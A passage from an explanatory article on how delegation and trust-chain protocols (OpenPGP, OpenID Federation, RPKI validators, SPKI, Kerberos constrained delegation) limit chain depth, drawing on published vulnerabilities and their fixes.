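- Level 1 makes Bob a trusted introducer, so Alice's software accepts Carol's key if Bob has signed it.
- Level 2 also lets Bob appoint Carol as an introducer at level 1.

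In general, a signature at level *n* marks the key's owner as trusted to make signatures at level *n* − 1. If Alice gives Bob level 1 and Bob gives Carol level 5, Alice's software accepts Carol's key but does not rely on keys that Carol signs. As with CAs, the chain passes on the power to vouch for keys, not permission to act for Alice.

When no number is given, OpenPGP behaves differently from the other systems. A signature with no trust level has the same effect as level 0, so Alice has to choose to extend the chain, whereas a CA in X.509 has to choose to limit it.

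The level is stored in one byte, so its maximum is 255. A message to the OpenPGP mailing list, *Scoped trust (signatures)*, describes how root CAs could give subordinate CAs level 255 to imitate the usual CA system. That level would hardly restrict anything. Nobody seems to have published figures on which levels people choose.

### OpenID Federation

OpenID Federation lets websites and login services check each other through organisations that vouch for them, without a separate agreement between every pair. A website publishes a signed statement about itself. An intermediate organisation signs a statement about the website, another organisation signs one about the intermediate, and so on until the chain reaches a trust anchor.

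The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Federation 1.1* (2026) lets the trust anchor or any intermediate set a `max_path_length` for the organisations below it. This is the maximum number of intermediates between the organisation that sets the limit and the website or login service at the end of the chain. A limit of zero allows no intermediates, but the organisation can still vouch for a website directly. If an organisation sets no limit, only the limits set elsewhere in the chain apply.

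For example, a chain that runs from a trust anchor through two intermediates to a website passes if the anchor's limit is 2 or more and fails if it is 1. The verifier applies every limit in the chain separately, so an intermediate cannot loosen the anchor's limit by setting a higher one or none.

These rules caused some confusion while the specification was in draft. De Marco, in *[Federation] max_path_length review*, suggested a simpler explanation in which zero meant "any". Another contributor, Mischa Salle, pointed out that zero meant none, and De Marco attributed the wording to a language slip. In *[Federation] Ambiguities in the definition of constraints in Entity Statements*, a developer who had implemented the limit predicted that different programs would count differently. The website's statement about itself is an extra link with no equivalent in X.509, and the developer feared that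 people would miscount by one. The final text counts intermediates and includes the two-intermediate example above.

The length limit does not protect against loops, because software applies it only after assembling a chain. Two intermediates could each name the other as the organisation above it, and software looking for a trust anchor might go back and forth between them. A separate rule forbids the software to fetch a statement it already has.

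Version 1.1 is a Final Specification, so its text will not change. Members of the OpenID Foundation approved it in a vote held from 21 April to 5 May 2026, according to the foundation's announcements. They had already approved version 1.0 by 85 votes to none, with 20 abstentions. Version 1.1 separates the general rules for building trust from those for particular login protocols, as its editor explains on the blog *self issued*.

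Italy provides the clearest evidence that any of these limits is used. Docs Italia's *Entity Configuration* says that the rules for the country's two national digital identity systems, SPID and CIE, require the trust anchor to set a `max_path_length`. The sample configuration in Docs Italia's *Esempi* sets it to 1. GARR's *Monitoring and Compliance in OpenID Federation*, a presentation on the CIE system, shows chains with at most one intermediary.

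The Italian rules put the limit in the trust anchor's statement about itself, whereas version 1.1 puts it in the statements the anchor signs about others. Software written only for version 1.1 might therefore miss Italy's limit, much as some X.509 software ignores a limit in a root certificate. But Docs Italia's *The Italian eID Federations* requires members to refresh the anchor's configuration every day, so the anchor could allow another layer of intermediates by publishing a higher number, which members should have within a day. An X.509 CA would have to replace a certificate to make the same change.

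### The limits compared

| Limit | Who sets it | What one unit counts | What zero permits | What a missing number means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy certificate `pCPathLenConstraint` | The person or program signing the proxy | One further proxy certificate | Using the proxy, but not signing another | No limit from this proxy |
| SAML `Count` | The party issuing the assertion | One further assertion based on this one | Using the assertion, but not issuing another from it | No numeric limit |
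| SAML `ProxyCount` | The service requesting the login | One step from an identity provider to the next | Login only at the provider that receives the request | No limit |
| OpenPGP trust level | The person signing the key | One introducer | Accepting the key, but not relying on its owner's signatures | The same as zero |
| OpenID Federation `max_path_length` | The trust anchor or an intermediate | One intermediate below the organisation setting the limit | Vouching directly for a website or login service | No limit beyond those set elsewhere in the chain |

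## Why cap chain length, and why did one group reject a number?

A protocol designer might limit chain length to stop loops, bound the verifier's work, limit how many parties receive a permission, or keep every recipient directly answerable to whoever granted it. The SPKI group, which began with a numeric limit and then dropped it, was arguing about the last two reasons. Its objections are much weaker against a limit meant to stop loops or bound the verifier's work, and other researchers disputed them even for permissions.

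### Loops

The most widely used hop limit on the internet applies to data packets rather than permissions. Every packet has a number in its header, called Time to Live in version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IP) and Hop Limit in version 6. Each router that receives a packet to forward subtracts one from the number and discards the packet if the result is zero. Suppose a fault leaves router A sending all traffic for Lisbon through router B, while B sends it through A. Without the number, every packet for Lisbon would go back and forth until someone repaired the fault. With a starting value of 64, a common default, each packet is discarded after 64 hops.

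Neither router has to recognise the packet or detect the loop. The starting value doesn't have to be precise either. Most internet routes need far fewer than 64 hops, so a sender can start at 64 without predicting the length of the route. A value that is three times too high only wastes some capacity during a fault.

Delegation can loop in the same way. The search agent might pass a task to the booking agent, which passes it back because the fare has changed, and each hop would produce another valid token. A count of remaining hops would end the loop. A rule against using the same party twice, like OpenID Federation's rule against fetching the same statement twice, would also end it, but an attacker could evade that rule by inventing a new party for every hop.

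### An endless chain of authorities

In 2021 Koen van Hove reported a flaw of this kind in software that protects internet routing. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) uses certificates to record which organisations hold which blocks of internet addresses, so networks can reject false claims about where to send traffic. Regional registries are the trust anchors and certify the CAs of organisations below them, and those CAs can certify others.

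The verifier in this system, called a validator, has to visit every CA, while a browser receives one chain, for the website it is visiting. The validator learns which CAs are below a given CA only by downloading certificates from that CA's repository.

NLnet Labs' *Security Advisories* describe the flaw, CVE-2021-43172, in its validator, Routinator. A malicious CA could create a child CA that contained only another CA, with its data in a different repository, and keep creating new ones as Routinator followed the chain. Versions up to 0.10.1 had no limit on chain length, so validation would never finish. Routinator would keep giving routers its old data, or give them none if it had only just started. One CA could therefore remotely disable the protection for any network that relied on the software.

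Routinator 0.10.2 fixed the problem by adding a setting called `max-ca-depth`, the maximum distance between a CA and the trust anchor, with a default of 32. It came out on 9 November 2021 as part of a coordinated disclosure by the University of Twente and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, according to NLnet Labs' *Routinator 0.10.2 ‘Skuffet, men ikke overrasket’ released* (2021). A second validator, OctoRPKI, also lacked a depth limit, which Tenable's *CVE-2021-3908* (2021) describes as making "tree traversal never end". *The Fault in Our Drafts* (Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) notes that RPKI's designers had already warned about long chains in the specification for RPKI repositories and proposed a maximum length, but did not suggest a figure.

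The operator of the verifier, Routinator, sets this limit in its configuration, and no CA has to put one in a certificate. A designer who only wants to limit the verifier's work can therefore leave depth out of the credential.

A depth limit guarantees that the run will end. Each CA's list of children is a finite file, so a tree with a fixed number of levels must be finite. But it can still be enormous, since 32 levels with two children per CA would hold about 8.6 billion CAs. When Jacobsen and colleagues tested the three main validators, all of them limited depth but none limited the number of children per CA, and a CA with many children could stall all three.

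Even a single chain within the limit can delay a validator for hours. *Stalloris* (2022) describes an attacker who needs only one small block of addresses and a script that repeatedly delegates it to a new CA. Each CA's repository then responds as slowly as the validator allows. With the chain at its maximum permitted depth, the attack delayed each Routinator, Fort and OctoRPKI update by 5 to 10 hours.

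The delay depends on two settings, the depth limit and the time the validator allows each repository. Jacobsen and colleagues measured both, using a repository that sent 100 bytes a second. Since a validator can't look for the next CA in a chain until it has finished with the previous one, multiplying the two gives a rough worst case for one chain:

| Validator | Depth limit | Time lost to each slow repository | Depth multiplied by time |
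|---|---|---|---|
| Routinator | 31 | 360 seconds | About 3 hours |
| rpki-client | 11 | 900 seconds | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Fort | 30 | 24 seconds | 12 minutes |

Fort allows a chain nearly three times as long as rpki-client does but would lose far less time, because it drops slow connections early. An attacker who stayed just above Fort's minimum speed could probably cause a delay of more than 12 minutes. Lowering Routinator's limit from 31 to 11 would help about as much as cutting its timeout by two-thirds, but neither change would address width. A limit on the total number of CAs visited, or on the total time, would address both length and width. The specification for RPKI's main download protocol calls for "some kind of bound" on work but doesn't explain how to apply one.

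### Three camps

SPKI certificates grant permissions, so SPKI's designers worried about who would end up with those permissions. An early draft, *Simple Public Key Certificate* (Ellison, Frantz and Thomas, 1997), attached a number called `MAY-DELEGATE` to each permission to show how many more delegations were allowed, from 0 to 254 or infinity. Each certificate in a chain needed a lower number than the one above it, except that infinity could follow infinity. A missing number meant zero, so the grantor had to choose to let the chain grow, as with OpenPGP trust levels.

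The group had replaced the number with a yes-or-no flag by September 1999, when it published its theory as RFC 2693. Ellison and colleagues describe three camps and note that each still had supporters after the decision.

The first camp wanted no control over delegation, because a ban is easy to evade. A holder who may not delegate can lend out the private key, or keep it and run a proxy service that signs whatever the intended delegate sends. The camp also thought a ban might teach people bad security habits.

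The second camp wanted the flag, and its example was the US Commerce Department, which then controlled exports of encryption software. The department might have a key with the authority to declare such software exportable, and might delegate that authority to manufacturers. It would want a legal agreement with each manufacturer, and the certificate would show that the manufacturer had signed it. If a manufacturer could pass the authority to a subcontractor, the subcontractor would have it without having signed anything. The department would therefore need a way to forbid manufacturers from delegating further.

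The third camp wanted a number, to control how far a permission could spread.

The group saw the logic of the first camp's argument but rejected its conclusion. The group assumed that people would value their private keys too much to lend them, or that the keys would be locked in hardware that prevented copying. It admitted that neither would stop a holder from running a signing service, though the lack of a network connection might.

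How much the evasion matters depends on what the ban is for. When a manufacturer signs on a subcontractor's behalf, the ban still keeps the manufacturer accountable, because the signature is its own and the Commerce Department can hold it to the agreement. But the ban fails to limit how many parties use the permission, and the verifier can no longer see that it has failed. Lending a key is also more dangerous than delegating a permission, since the borrower can do everything the key allows. The possibility of evasion is not a reason to prefer either a flag or a number, because a holder can evade a limit of zero in the same way as a flag set to false.

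### One more level

The group rejected a numeric limit for two reasons. One was that nobody could predict the right depth. Ellison and colleagues write that "one can always need to go one more level down", and give the example of a temporary signing key for a laptop.

Suppose a company has three levels of management between the owner of a database and the staff who use it, and the owner sets the limit to fit that chain exactly. A member of staff who is about to travel creates a temporary key for her laptop so that her main key can stay in the office. Delegating to the temporary key takes one more hop than the limit allows. She can ask for new certificates at every level from the owner down, or she can take her main key with her, which is the sort of bad habit the first camp predicted a limit would produce.

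Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum addressed these arguments directly in *Delegation Logic*. They published the first version of this language for writing permissions and policies as logical rules in 1999, the same year as RFC 2693. It allows both numeric depth limits and unlimited delegation, so anyone who wants only a yes-or-no choice can still have one.

Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum reply first that predictability depends on the application. SPKI was for general use, and they were not convinced that nobody in any application could predict an adequate depth. They add that the laptop example supports using a number. If the database owner wants staff to use temporary keys but not to share access with one another, a flag can only forbid the temporary keys or allow chains of any length, whereas a number can allow exactly one further hop. They concede that a member of staff could misuse that hop by giving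 access to a colleague, but the colleague could not pass it on.

The laptop key is a problem because it adds a key to the chain without adding a person. X.509's exemption for self-issued certificates handles the same problem, but a CA can abuse it because the CA decides when to use it. Delegation Logic has a safer alternative called a representation statement, which declares that a key stands for a named party. Conclusions drawn from the statement don't count toward the depth limit, and only the verifier can make one. Bob therefore can't avoid using a hop to delegate to Carol by declaring that Carol is Bob. A representation statement could also let a travelling employee use a laptop key without adding a hop, provided the verifier had a reliable way to learn whose key it was.

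Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum also give what they call a more philosophical reason for using numbers, which is that trust is not transitive. Bob may trust Carl to say whether a customer has good credit, and Carl may trust David on the same question, but Bob shouldn't necessarily trust David, because Carl might judge customers well and choose advisers badly. Bob can allow no further hops if he trusts only Carl's judgment of credit, or one if he also trusts Carl's choice of advisers. At least at first, each extra hop means something different. But they find it hard to imagine a decision that would depend on whether the depth was 7 or 8, and they expect the largest number in normal use to be below five.

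This suggests that the prediction problem is real but more serious for some limits than for others. To stop loops or restrict the verifier's work, a designer can choose a number far above any legitimate chain length and need not predict much. RPKI validators seem to work with limits as different as 11 and 31. The Commerce Department doesn't need to predict anything either, because it wants a limit of zero. The problem is most serious between these extremes, when the grantor wants a limit close to the chain's real length to keep a permission from spreading. A limit that is too low blocks honest work, and somebody can misuse any spare hop.

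### Counting the recipients

The SPKI group's other argument was that nothing limited width, so a depth limit was "not a tight control on proliferation".

The arithmetic bears this out. If every holder delegates to *w* others and the chain may run for *d* hops, the number of parties that receive the permission, not counting the first holder, is

*w* + *w*² + … + *w*ᵈ

If each party can delegate to ten others and the depth limit is 2, a permission can reach 10 + 100 = 110 parties. If each can delegate to two others and the limit is 5, it can reach 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62. The permission reaches just over half as many parties in the second case, even though the chain can be more than twice as long.

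| Delegates per holder | Limit of 1 hop | Limit of 2 | Limit of 3 | Limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 62 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 1,110 | 111,110 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,100 | 1,010,100 | About 10 billion |

The column alone is not enough to tell how many parties have the permission, unless the limit is zero. The table omits that limit because no party ever has the permission in that case.

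A limit on width would be harder to enforce than a limit on depth. The airline that checks the booking agent's request sees one chain, from Alice's grant down to that agent, so it can count the hops. It can't see from that chain whether the search agent has signed tokens for a hundred other booking agents. A rule such as "at most ten delegates" would need someone to keep a tally, perhaps a central server that approves every delegation. An RPKI validator could be written to count the children of each CA, because it downloads the whole tree.

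The group was right that a depth limit is loose, but the flag it chose instead is looser, because once the flag is true, the permission can spread to any width and any depth. If each holder delegates to ten others, cutting the limit from 3 hops to 2 reduces the recipients from 1,110 to 110. The flag allows no such adjustment. Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum see no reason to give up control of depth because control of width is difficult, and their argument is clearly stronger. The group might have made a better case by appealing to simplicity. In the 1997 draft, it promised "the bare minimum of options", and a true-or-false field is certainly easier to get right than a counter, as the off-by-one confusions in OpenID Federation show.

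Delegation Logic also claims that its language can control width. In its example, Alice lets Bob share a confidential document with any number of people in a particular organisation. She creates a temporary key and grants access only to people approved both by Bob and under that key. She signs a single rule with the key, approving anyone Carl certifies as a member, and then discards the private half. Bob names David and John, but Carl has certified only David, so only David gets access.

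This is a useful control, but it isn't width as the table uses the term. Alice has limited who may receive the document but not how many people may, so if the organisation has 5,000 members, Bob can give it to all of them.

### Limiting who instead of how many

For many permissions, the grantor mainly cares about who receives them. Bandmann, Dam and Sadighi Firozabadi built a scheme on that idea in *Constrained Delegation*. They object that the standard approach only lets a grantor forbid delegation, or allow it and lose any real control over what follows. They mention a fixed maximum depth as one step beyond this, citing an early paper on Delegation Logic. Their own scheme lets the grantor describe the permitted shape of the chain.

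Their main example is outsourcing. Company A has sensitive documents and hires company B to manage access to them. B's staff should be able to give A's people access, and to organise that work among themselves, but should never read the documents. A grants the permission with a pattern:

B₀ B\* A

The first holder must belong to B₀, a group within B that A trusts. Any number of holders from B, including none, can follow, and the chain ends with someone from A, who may read the documents. The notation comes from regular expressions, a standard way to describe patterns in text, in which an asterisk means "zero or more". Each holder can tighten but not loosen the rest of the pattern before passing it on.

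Company A doesn't have to know how many layers of management B has, which removes the prediction problem. It also doesn't matter much how many of B's staff can assign access, since none of them can use it. In a military version, Sweden's command lets a United Nations headquarters pass on access to Swedish surveillance information through any number of headquarters staff, as long as the final recipients are UN-affiliated personnel. Another pattern lets UN staff prepare access to a country's supplies in advance, but blocks the final grant until an emergency.

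SPKI could not easily have adopted this. Its designers saw no benefit in stopping someone who may delegate a permission from also using it, because that person could create a second key and delegate to that. Bandmann and colleagues avoid this problem by tying each step to membership of a group instead of possession of a key, so a new key doesn't turn one of B's staff into one of A's. Their scheme requires a central authorisation server that records who belongs to each group and approves every delegation as it happens, whereas SPKI let holders sign certificates for one another without asking anyone.

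*A Delegation Based Model for Distributed Trust*, a paper by Kagal, Finin and Peng from around the same time, written for a workshop on autonomous agents, describes a way to restrict further delegation without setting a specific depth. *Constrained Role-based Delegation* deals with systems where people delegate a whole role, such as a job function, instead of single permissions. It cites Bandmann and colleagues' work on controlling the delegation tree and remarks that enforcing such constraints had received little attention.

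A pattern controls who may hold a permission better than a number does, but it doesn't prevent loops. B\* allows a chain of any length inside company B, including one that passes the same request back and forth between two departments indefinitely. Bandmann and colleagues suggest an extension that replaces the asterisk with a range, such as zero to five holders from B. The top of that range is a depth limit, which company A could set high.

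## How does Kerberos limit delegation without counting hops?

Kerberos has no depth limit. It controls delegation with yes-or-no flags on tickets and, in the version Microsoft developed for Windows, with lists of which services may act for users at which other services. The lists can also limit the length of a chain, depending on which pairs of services administrators have allowed. Some sets of pairs allow a chain of any length.

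### A web server that needs a database

Suppose Alice opens her company's expenses website, and the web server has to fetch her expense claims from a database that has its own access rules. Her browser has sent the web server a Kerberos ticket, but the database won't accept that ticket.

If the web server logged in to the database under its own account, every request would come from that account. The account would need permission to read everybody's claims, and the database would have to rely on the web server to show each person the right ones. For the database to apply its own rules to Alice's requests, the web server needs a ticket for the database in her name, and it has to get one without knowing her password.

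Microsoft's *Windows Server 2003 Kerberos Extensions* describes a test of this arrangement. A browser calls a web service, which runs a small program inside a SQL Server database, and that program returns its caller's name. When delegation works, the web service and the database both report the name of the person at the browser.

### Flags on the ticket

When Alice logs in, the KDC gives her a ticket-granting ticket (TGT). Her computer presents the TGT to the KDC whenever she needs a ticket for a service, so she doesn't have to type her password each time. Two flags in the original protocol control whether other machines can get tickets in her name.

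The PROXIABLE flag lets the KDC issue a ticket for use from another machine's network address, as long as the new ticket is not a TGT. Neuman and colleagues give the example of a print server that has to read a user's file. The user's computer would get a file server ticket that is valid from the print server's address, and pass it to the print server. With that ticket, the print server can act for the user only at the service her computer chose.

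The FORWARDABLE flag also lets the KDC issue a TGT for use from another machine. That machine can then get tickets for any service Alice can use, which Neuman and colleagues call "complete use of the client's identity". This suits someone who logs in to a remote computer and wants to work as if sitting in front of it. Alice's software asks for a proxiable TGT by default, but asks for a forwardable one only if she requests it.

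Both flags are yes-or-no controls, like the one the SPKI group chose. If a forwarded TGT is itself forwardable, it can go on to a third machine, then a fourth. The KDC marks the forwarded TGT, and every ticket it issues from that TGT, as FORWARDED, so a service can tell that forwarding has happened but not how many times.

Turning FORWARDABLE off does not stop a determined user either. Alice can get the same result by typing her password on the remote machine, which is riskier than forwarding a ticket if someone else controls that machine.

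### Unconstrained delegation

Windows 2000 used forwarded TGTs to solve the web server's problem. Microsoft's *1.3.3 Protocol Overview* sets out the messages, which in Alice's case would be:

1. Alice's computer asks the KDC for a forwarded TGT, in addition to the TGT she already has.
2. It sends the web server an ordinary ticket for the web server, together with the forwarded TGT and the temporary key needed to use it.
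3. The web server presents the forwarded TGT to the KDC and asks for a ticket to the database.
4. The KDC issues a ticket that names Alice, and not the web server, as the client.
5. The web server presents that ticket, and the database treats the request as Alice's.

In step 4, the KDC would have issued a ticket for the payroll system or Alice's email just as readily, which is why administrators call this unconstrained delegation. An administrator can choose which servers receive forwarded TGTs, but cannot restrict what those servers do with them. Even that choice is only advisory, because the KDC marks tickets for approved servers OK-AS-DELEGATE and the user's software may ignore the flag.

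The web server also keeps each visitor's TGT in memory. Guo (2025) warns in *Microsoft’s guidance to help mitigate critical threats to Active Directory Domain Services* that an attacker who takes over the server can extract these TGTs and act as any of those users throughout the network. If a domain administrator has visited the website, the attacker may get control of the whole domain, meaning all the accounts and machines that its domain controllers manage. Domain controllers are the central servers of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts, and they run the KDC.

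### Constrained delegation, message by message

Windows Server 2003 added a safer method, constrained delegation. Its technical name is S4U2proxy, short for "Service for User to Proxy". A domain administrator gives each service account a list of the other services to which it may delegate, and the KDC enforces the list:

1. Alice's computer sends the web server an ordinary ticket for the web server, without a TGT. The ticket must have the FORWARDABLE flag on.
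2. The web server asks the KDC for a ticket to the database. It presents its own TGT to show which service it is, and attaches Alice's ticket as evidence that it is acting for her.
3. The KDC checks that Alice's ticket is forwardable and that the database is on the web server's list. It also checks the signature on the ticket's privilege attribute certificate (PAC), a block of data about what Alice is allowed to do.
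4. The KDC issues a ticket for the database, with Alice's name as the client and the authorization data from her original ticket. It gives the matching temporary key to the web server.
5. The web server presents the new ticket, and the database treats the request as Alice's.

If the database is not on the list, the KDC refuses the request in step 3. An attacker who takes over the web server can therefore reach only the services on its list. The list also limits the width of delegation, since a service with three entries can delegate to at most three others.

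S4U2proxy gives Alice less control than the older methods. Her computer chooses the service for a proxy ticket, and it at least decides whether to send a forwarded TGT. Under S4U2proxy, the web server and the administrator decide instead. Microsoft states that the client has no control over this delegation and cannot detect it.

An administrator can still block all delegation for Alice by changing a setting on her account or adding it to the Protected Users group. The KDC must then not issue her forwardable or proxiable tickets, according to Microsoft's *3.3.5.1 Request Flag Ticket-issuing Behavior*. This has the same effect as a depth limit of zero on everything done in her name, but there is no equivalent setting for a limit of one or two.

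### When the user has no ticket

S4U2proxy needs a ticket from Alice as evidence, but she won't have sent one if she logged in to the website through an ordinary web form. In that case, the web server can use a companion method, S4U2self ("Service for User to Self"), to give the KDC Alice's username and ask for a ticket to itself in her name.

The KDC relies on the web server to check the user's identity. In one of Microsoft's samples for Windows Server 2003, a user logs in through a form and then types the username that the application should use for Kerberos, and the KDC never sees a password.

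A ticket from S4U2self works only at the service that requested it, which can use it to look up the user's permissions. The service can also use the ticket as evidence for S4U2proxy, but only if the ticket is forwardable. Under the 2003 design, the KDC makes it forwardable only if a domain administrator has turned on a separate setting, Trusted-to-Authenticate-for-Delegation, for the web server's account.

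With both methods available, the web server can act as almost any user at any service on its list, including users who have never visited the website. Microsoft's *5.1 Security Considerations for Implementers* warns that this gives a service "a degree of power similar to that of the KDC itself", and that such services need protection nearly as strong as the KDC's. That standard is demanding for a web server because it has to accept connections from many more people than administrators would give access to the KDC.

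### Letting the target decide

In the 2003 design, a domain administrator configured the list on the web server's account. The person running the database had no way to know which web servers could reach it on behalf of users, even though a break-in at any of them put the database at risk.

Windows Server 2012 introduced resource-based constrained delegation, which puts a list on the target instead. The database's owner names the services that may delegate to it. According to Microsoft's *Kerberos constrained delegation overview*, this moves the decision from the administrator of the delegating service's domain to the owner of the resource. It also allows constrained delegation between services in different domains, which earlier versions of Windows did not.

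The KDC checks the target's list if the delegating service's own list does not permit the request, as Microsoft's *3.2.5.2.3 Using ServicesAllowedToReceiveForwardedTicketsFrom* explains. Permission from either list is enough, so a database's owner can allow a web server that the domain administrator never listed, but leaving a server off the database's list does not block it if the administrator has listed it.

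In the resource-based form, the KDC also ignores the Trusted-to-Authenticate-for-Delegation setting and behaves as if it were always on, because the setting belongs to the web server's account and the database's owner now makes the decision. However, the KDC marks each ticket to show whether the user proved their identity or a service merely asserted it. The owner can write an access rule that refuses asserted identities, but has to know to write one.

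### A chain of four services

The ticket that the KDC issues through S4U2proxy is forwardable (Microsoft, *4.3 S4U2proxy Example*, 2014), so if the lists allow it, the database can use the ticket as evidence to reach another service as Alice, and that service can do the same.

The KDC records each step in a part of the PAC called `S4U_DELEGATION_INFO`. It has three fields: the service the new ticket is for, the number of services that have delegated so far, and their names. Microsoft's *S4U_DELEGATION_INFO and Constrained Delegation* works through a chain in which service A reaches B for a user, B reaches C, and C reaches D. Microsoft gives the contents of the last ticket, and the KDC's rules determine the others:

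| Ticket | `S4U2proxyTarget` | `TransitedListSize` | `S4UTransitedServices` |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own ticket for A | No record | No record | No record |
| A's ticket for B | B | 1 | A |
| B's ticket for C | C | 2 | A, B |
| C's ticket for D | D | 3 | A, B, C |

If A is at depth 0, `TransitedListSize` equals the depth of the service that receives the ticket. Kerberos therefore counts the hops but doesn't use the count. Microsoft requires the KDC to copy the existing record, add the delegating service's name and increase `TransitedListSize` by one. The rule sets no maximum and doesn't require the KDC to check whether the name is already on the list.

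The record is for audit, like OAuth's nested list of actors. Windows can write the names to its security log, where an administrator can see how a request reached D. D can also use the list to confirm that the ticket did not come directly from the user. D still treats the request as the user's own, but the intermediaries remain identifiable, so S4U2proxy is closer to delegation than a forwarded TGT is.

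A control based on the names would be hard to make reliable. In 2021 Andreas Schneider, a developer of Samba, an open-source program that works with Windows networks, asked Microsoft what format the names should take. A Microsoft engineer replied in *MS-PAC* (McCashland, 2021) that there were no formatting requirements because the entries are "just used for auditing". One service could therefore appear under two names, and software that looked for repeats might miss a loop. The number would be easier to use. The KDC issues every ticket in the chain and updates the number, so it could compare the number with a maximum before issuing the next ticket.

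### The longest route

Without such a maximum, the length of a chain depends on the lists. If each permitted pair is drawn as an arrow from the delegating service to its target, a chain can only follow the arrows, so the longest route is the most hops a chain can have.

Suppose a company has four services. A is a website, B handles orders, C stores documents and D is an archive. At first A may delegate to B, and C may delegate to D:

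```
A ---> B          C ---> D
```

No chain can run for more than one hop. Then the company decides that the order service should attach documents to orders, and an administrator allows B to delegate to C:

```
A ---> B ---> C ---> D
```

The longest route has gone from one hop to three. The administrator approved one new pair, B to C, but the change also opened routes from A to C, from A to D and from B to D. In general, if *k* services can already reach B and C can already reach *m* others, the new pair can connect up to

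(*k* + 1) × (*m* + 1)

combinations of starting point and destination. Here that is 2 × 2 = 4. In a company where 20 services lead to B and C leads to 30 others, it could be 21 × 31 = 651.

With resource-based delegation, C's owner can add B to C's list without knowing that A delegates to B or which services lie beyond D. Moving the lists to the target services let owners decide with better knowledge of their own service, but it also meant that nobody had to review all the delegations together.

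Now suppose the archive has to check old orders, so someone allows D to delegate to B:

```
A ---> B ---> C ---> D
       ^             |
       |             |
       +-------------+
```

The arrows form a loop, so there is no longest route. A faulty program could send a request from B to C to D and back to B indefinitely, and the KDC would approve every hop. The list of names would grow with each hop, so the ticket might eventually become too large for some program to handle, but the protocol doesn't specify when. If the arrows form no loops, a chain among *n* services can have at most *n* − 1 hops, which is three in this example but could be hundreds in a large organisation.

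If an attacker takes over A, the KDC will still issue A tickets only for B, even when the route continues to C and D. To reach C, the attacker has to send B a request that it would normally pass on, or take over B as well. A forwarded TGT would have let the attacker go straight to C or D. The longest route therefore limits how far authority can travel, but how far it actually travels depends on the programs running on B and C.

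A depth limit could also enforce some rules that the lists cannot. The company might want B to fetch documents for people who use the order service directly, but not for requests that arrive through the website. The KDC can't enforce this rule because it checks only the current pair, B and C, regardless of how the request reached B. A depth limit of one would allow the direct requests and block the others, because C is one hop from a user who starts at B and two hops from a user who starts at A. With lists alone, the company would have to run a second copy of B under a separate account, let A delegate only to that copy, and keep the copy from delegating to C.

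### A flag that a service could change

S4U2proxy depends on the KDC being able to trust the FORWARDABLE flag in the evidence ticket. On 10 November 2020, Microsoft's *Kerberos KDC Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2020) disclosed a flaw, CVE-2020-17049, that made the flag untrustworthy. Jake Karnes of the security company NetSPI had found that a compromised service with permission to use constrained delegation could alter a ticket that was not valid for delegation and make the KDC accept it. The flaw undermined the protection for users whose accounts forbid delegation, because that protection works by keeping the flag off.

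The flaw was possible because a service holds the key that protects its own tickets. K5Wiki's *Projects/Services4User*, a plan to add the same methods to MIT's Kerberos software, had noted years earlier that the KDC must confirm that it issued the evidence ticket. Windows did this by checking the KDC's signature on the PAC, but that signature did not cover the FORWARDABLE flag, which is outside the PAC.

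Microsoft fixed the flaw by adding a second signature that covers everything in the ticket except the PAC. The KDC makes this signature with a key that ordinary services do not have, so it can detect a change to the flag. Microsoft introduced the fix in stages because a KDC could not require signed tickets until every domain controller was producing them and the unsigned ones had expired. In December, Microsoft corrected problems caused by the November update, and it made the signatures compulsory in July 2021. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 6.6 out of 10 and knew of no attacks when it published the advisory.

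A numeric limit in the same part of the ticket would have had the same weakness, since a service that could turn on a flag could also have raised a number. X.509 avoids this problem because the party above a CA signs the certificate that contains the limit, and the CA does not have that party's key.

### Criticism of the resource-based form

Critics of resource-based delegation found that the KDC sometimes accepted evidence tickets with the forwardable flag off, which Microsoft's specification requires it to refuse. Isaac Boukris reported in January 2020 that a Windows KDC had issued him a ticket in this way. The KDC required a forwardable ticket when he allowed the same pair of services through both the older list and the resource-based one, but not after he removed the older permission, so removing a permission had weakened the check.

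Nadendla (2020), in *[MS-SFU]Errata from 2019/12/09*, replied for Microsoft that the KDC would consider such a ticket as long as the user's account was not marked as sensitive, but that this behaviour "isn't intended". It was still causing confusion in July 2021, when Mehta (2021), in *Query regarding S4U2Self protocol extension*, pointed other users of MIT's software to a January 2019 article, *Wagging the Dog*, that had demonstrated it. The strictest setting, marking an account as sensitive, still worked, but administrators who relied on the flag to restrict a service had less protection than the specification described.

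Another objection is that the resource-based form lets anyone who gains the right to change a target's list decide who may act as other users there. Under the older form, only a domain administrator could allow a new pair. In April 2022 a security researcher published KrbRelayUp, a tool that originally used the resource-based form to gain full control of a Windows computer. Microsoft responded by urging customers to require signatures on requests to change the directory where the lists are kept. It had recommended that setting since 2019 but had not made it the default.

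A more recent flaw, CVE-2025-60704, affected S4U2self and S4U2proxy themselves. *You win some, you CheckSum*, by the security company Silverfort, describes how an attacker who could intercept network traffic could use the flaw to impersonate other users and ultimately take over a domain. Silverfort traced it partly to how the protocol ties a user's identity to a request. Microsoft issued a fix on 11 November 2025.

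An attacker could do serious damage with any of these weaknesses in a single hop, so only a depth limit of zero would have helped. For the 2020 flaw, that limit would also have needed the new signature to protect it in the ticket.

### Microsoft's current advice

In guidance from December 2025, Guo tells organisations to remove unconstrained delegation. Until they do, he advises them to mark privileged accounts as "sensitive and cannot be delegated", add high-risk accounts to Protected Users, and turn on Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects credentials held in memory. None of these measures concerns the length of a delegation chain.

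Adding a list to a server is not enough if the server still receives forwarded TGTs. When a Windows service acts for a user, its software looks for a forwarded TGT first and tries S4U2proxy only if there isn't one. A company that sets up constrained delegation without turning off TGT forwarding may therefore keep using forwarded TGTs without noticing.

Microsoft's monitoring service checks the delegation lists for risky pairs. According to Microsoft's *New Kerberos delegation types and columns in our identity security posture assessments*, it flags any case where a non-sensitive account may delegate to a sensitive one, and any sensitive account with a resource-based list. If administrators have labelled their services correctly, checking one pair at a time catches the most dangerous routes, however long they are, because any route that starts at a non-sensitive service and ends at a sensitive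 one must include a hop from a non-sensitive service to a sensitive one.

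## What does OAuth token exchange record, and what does it enforce?

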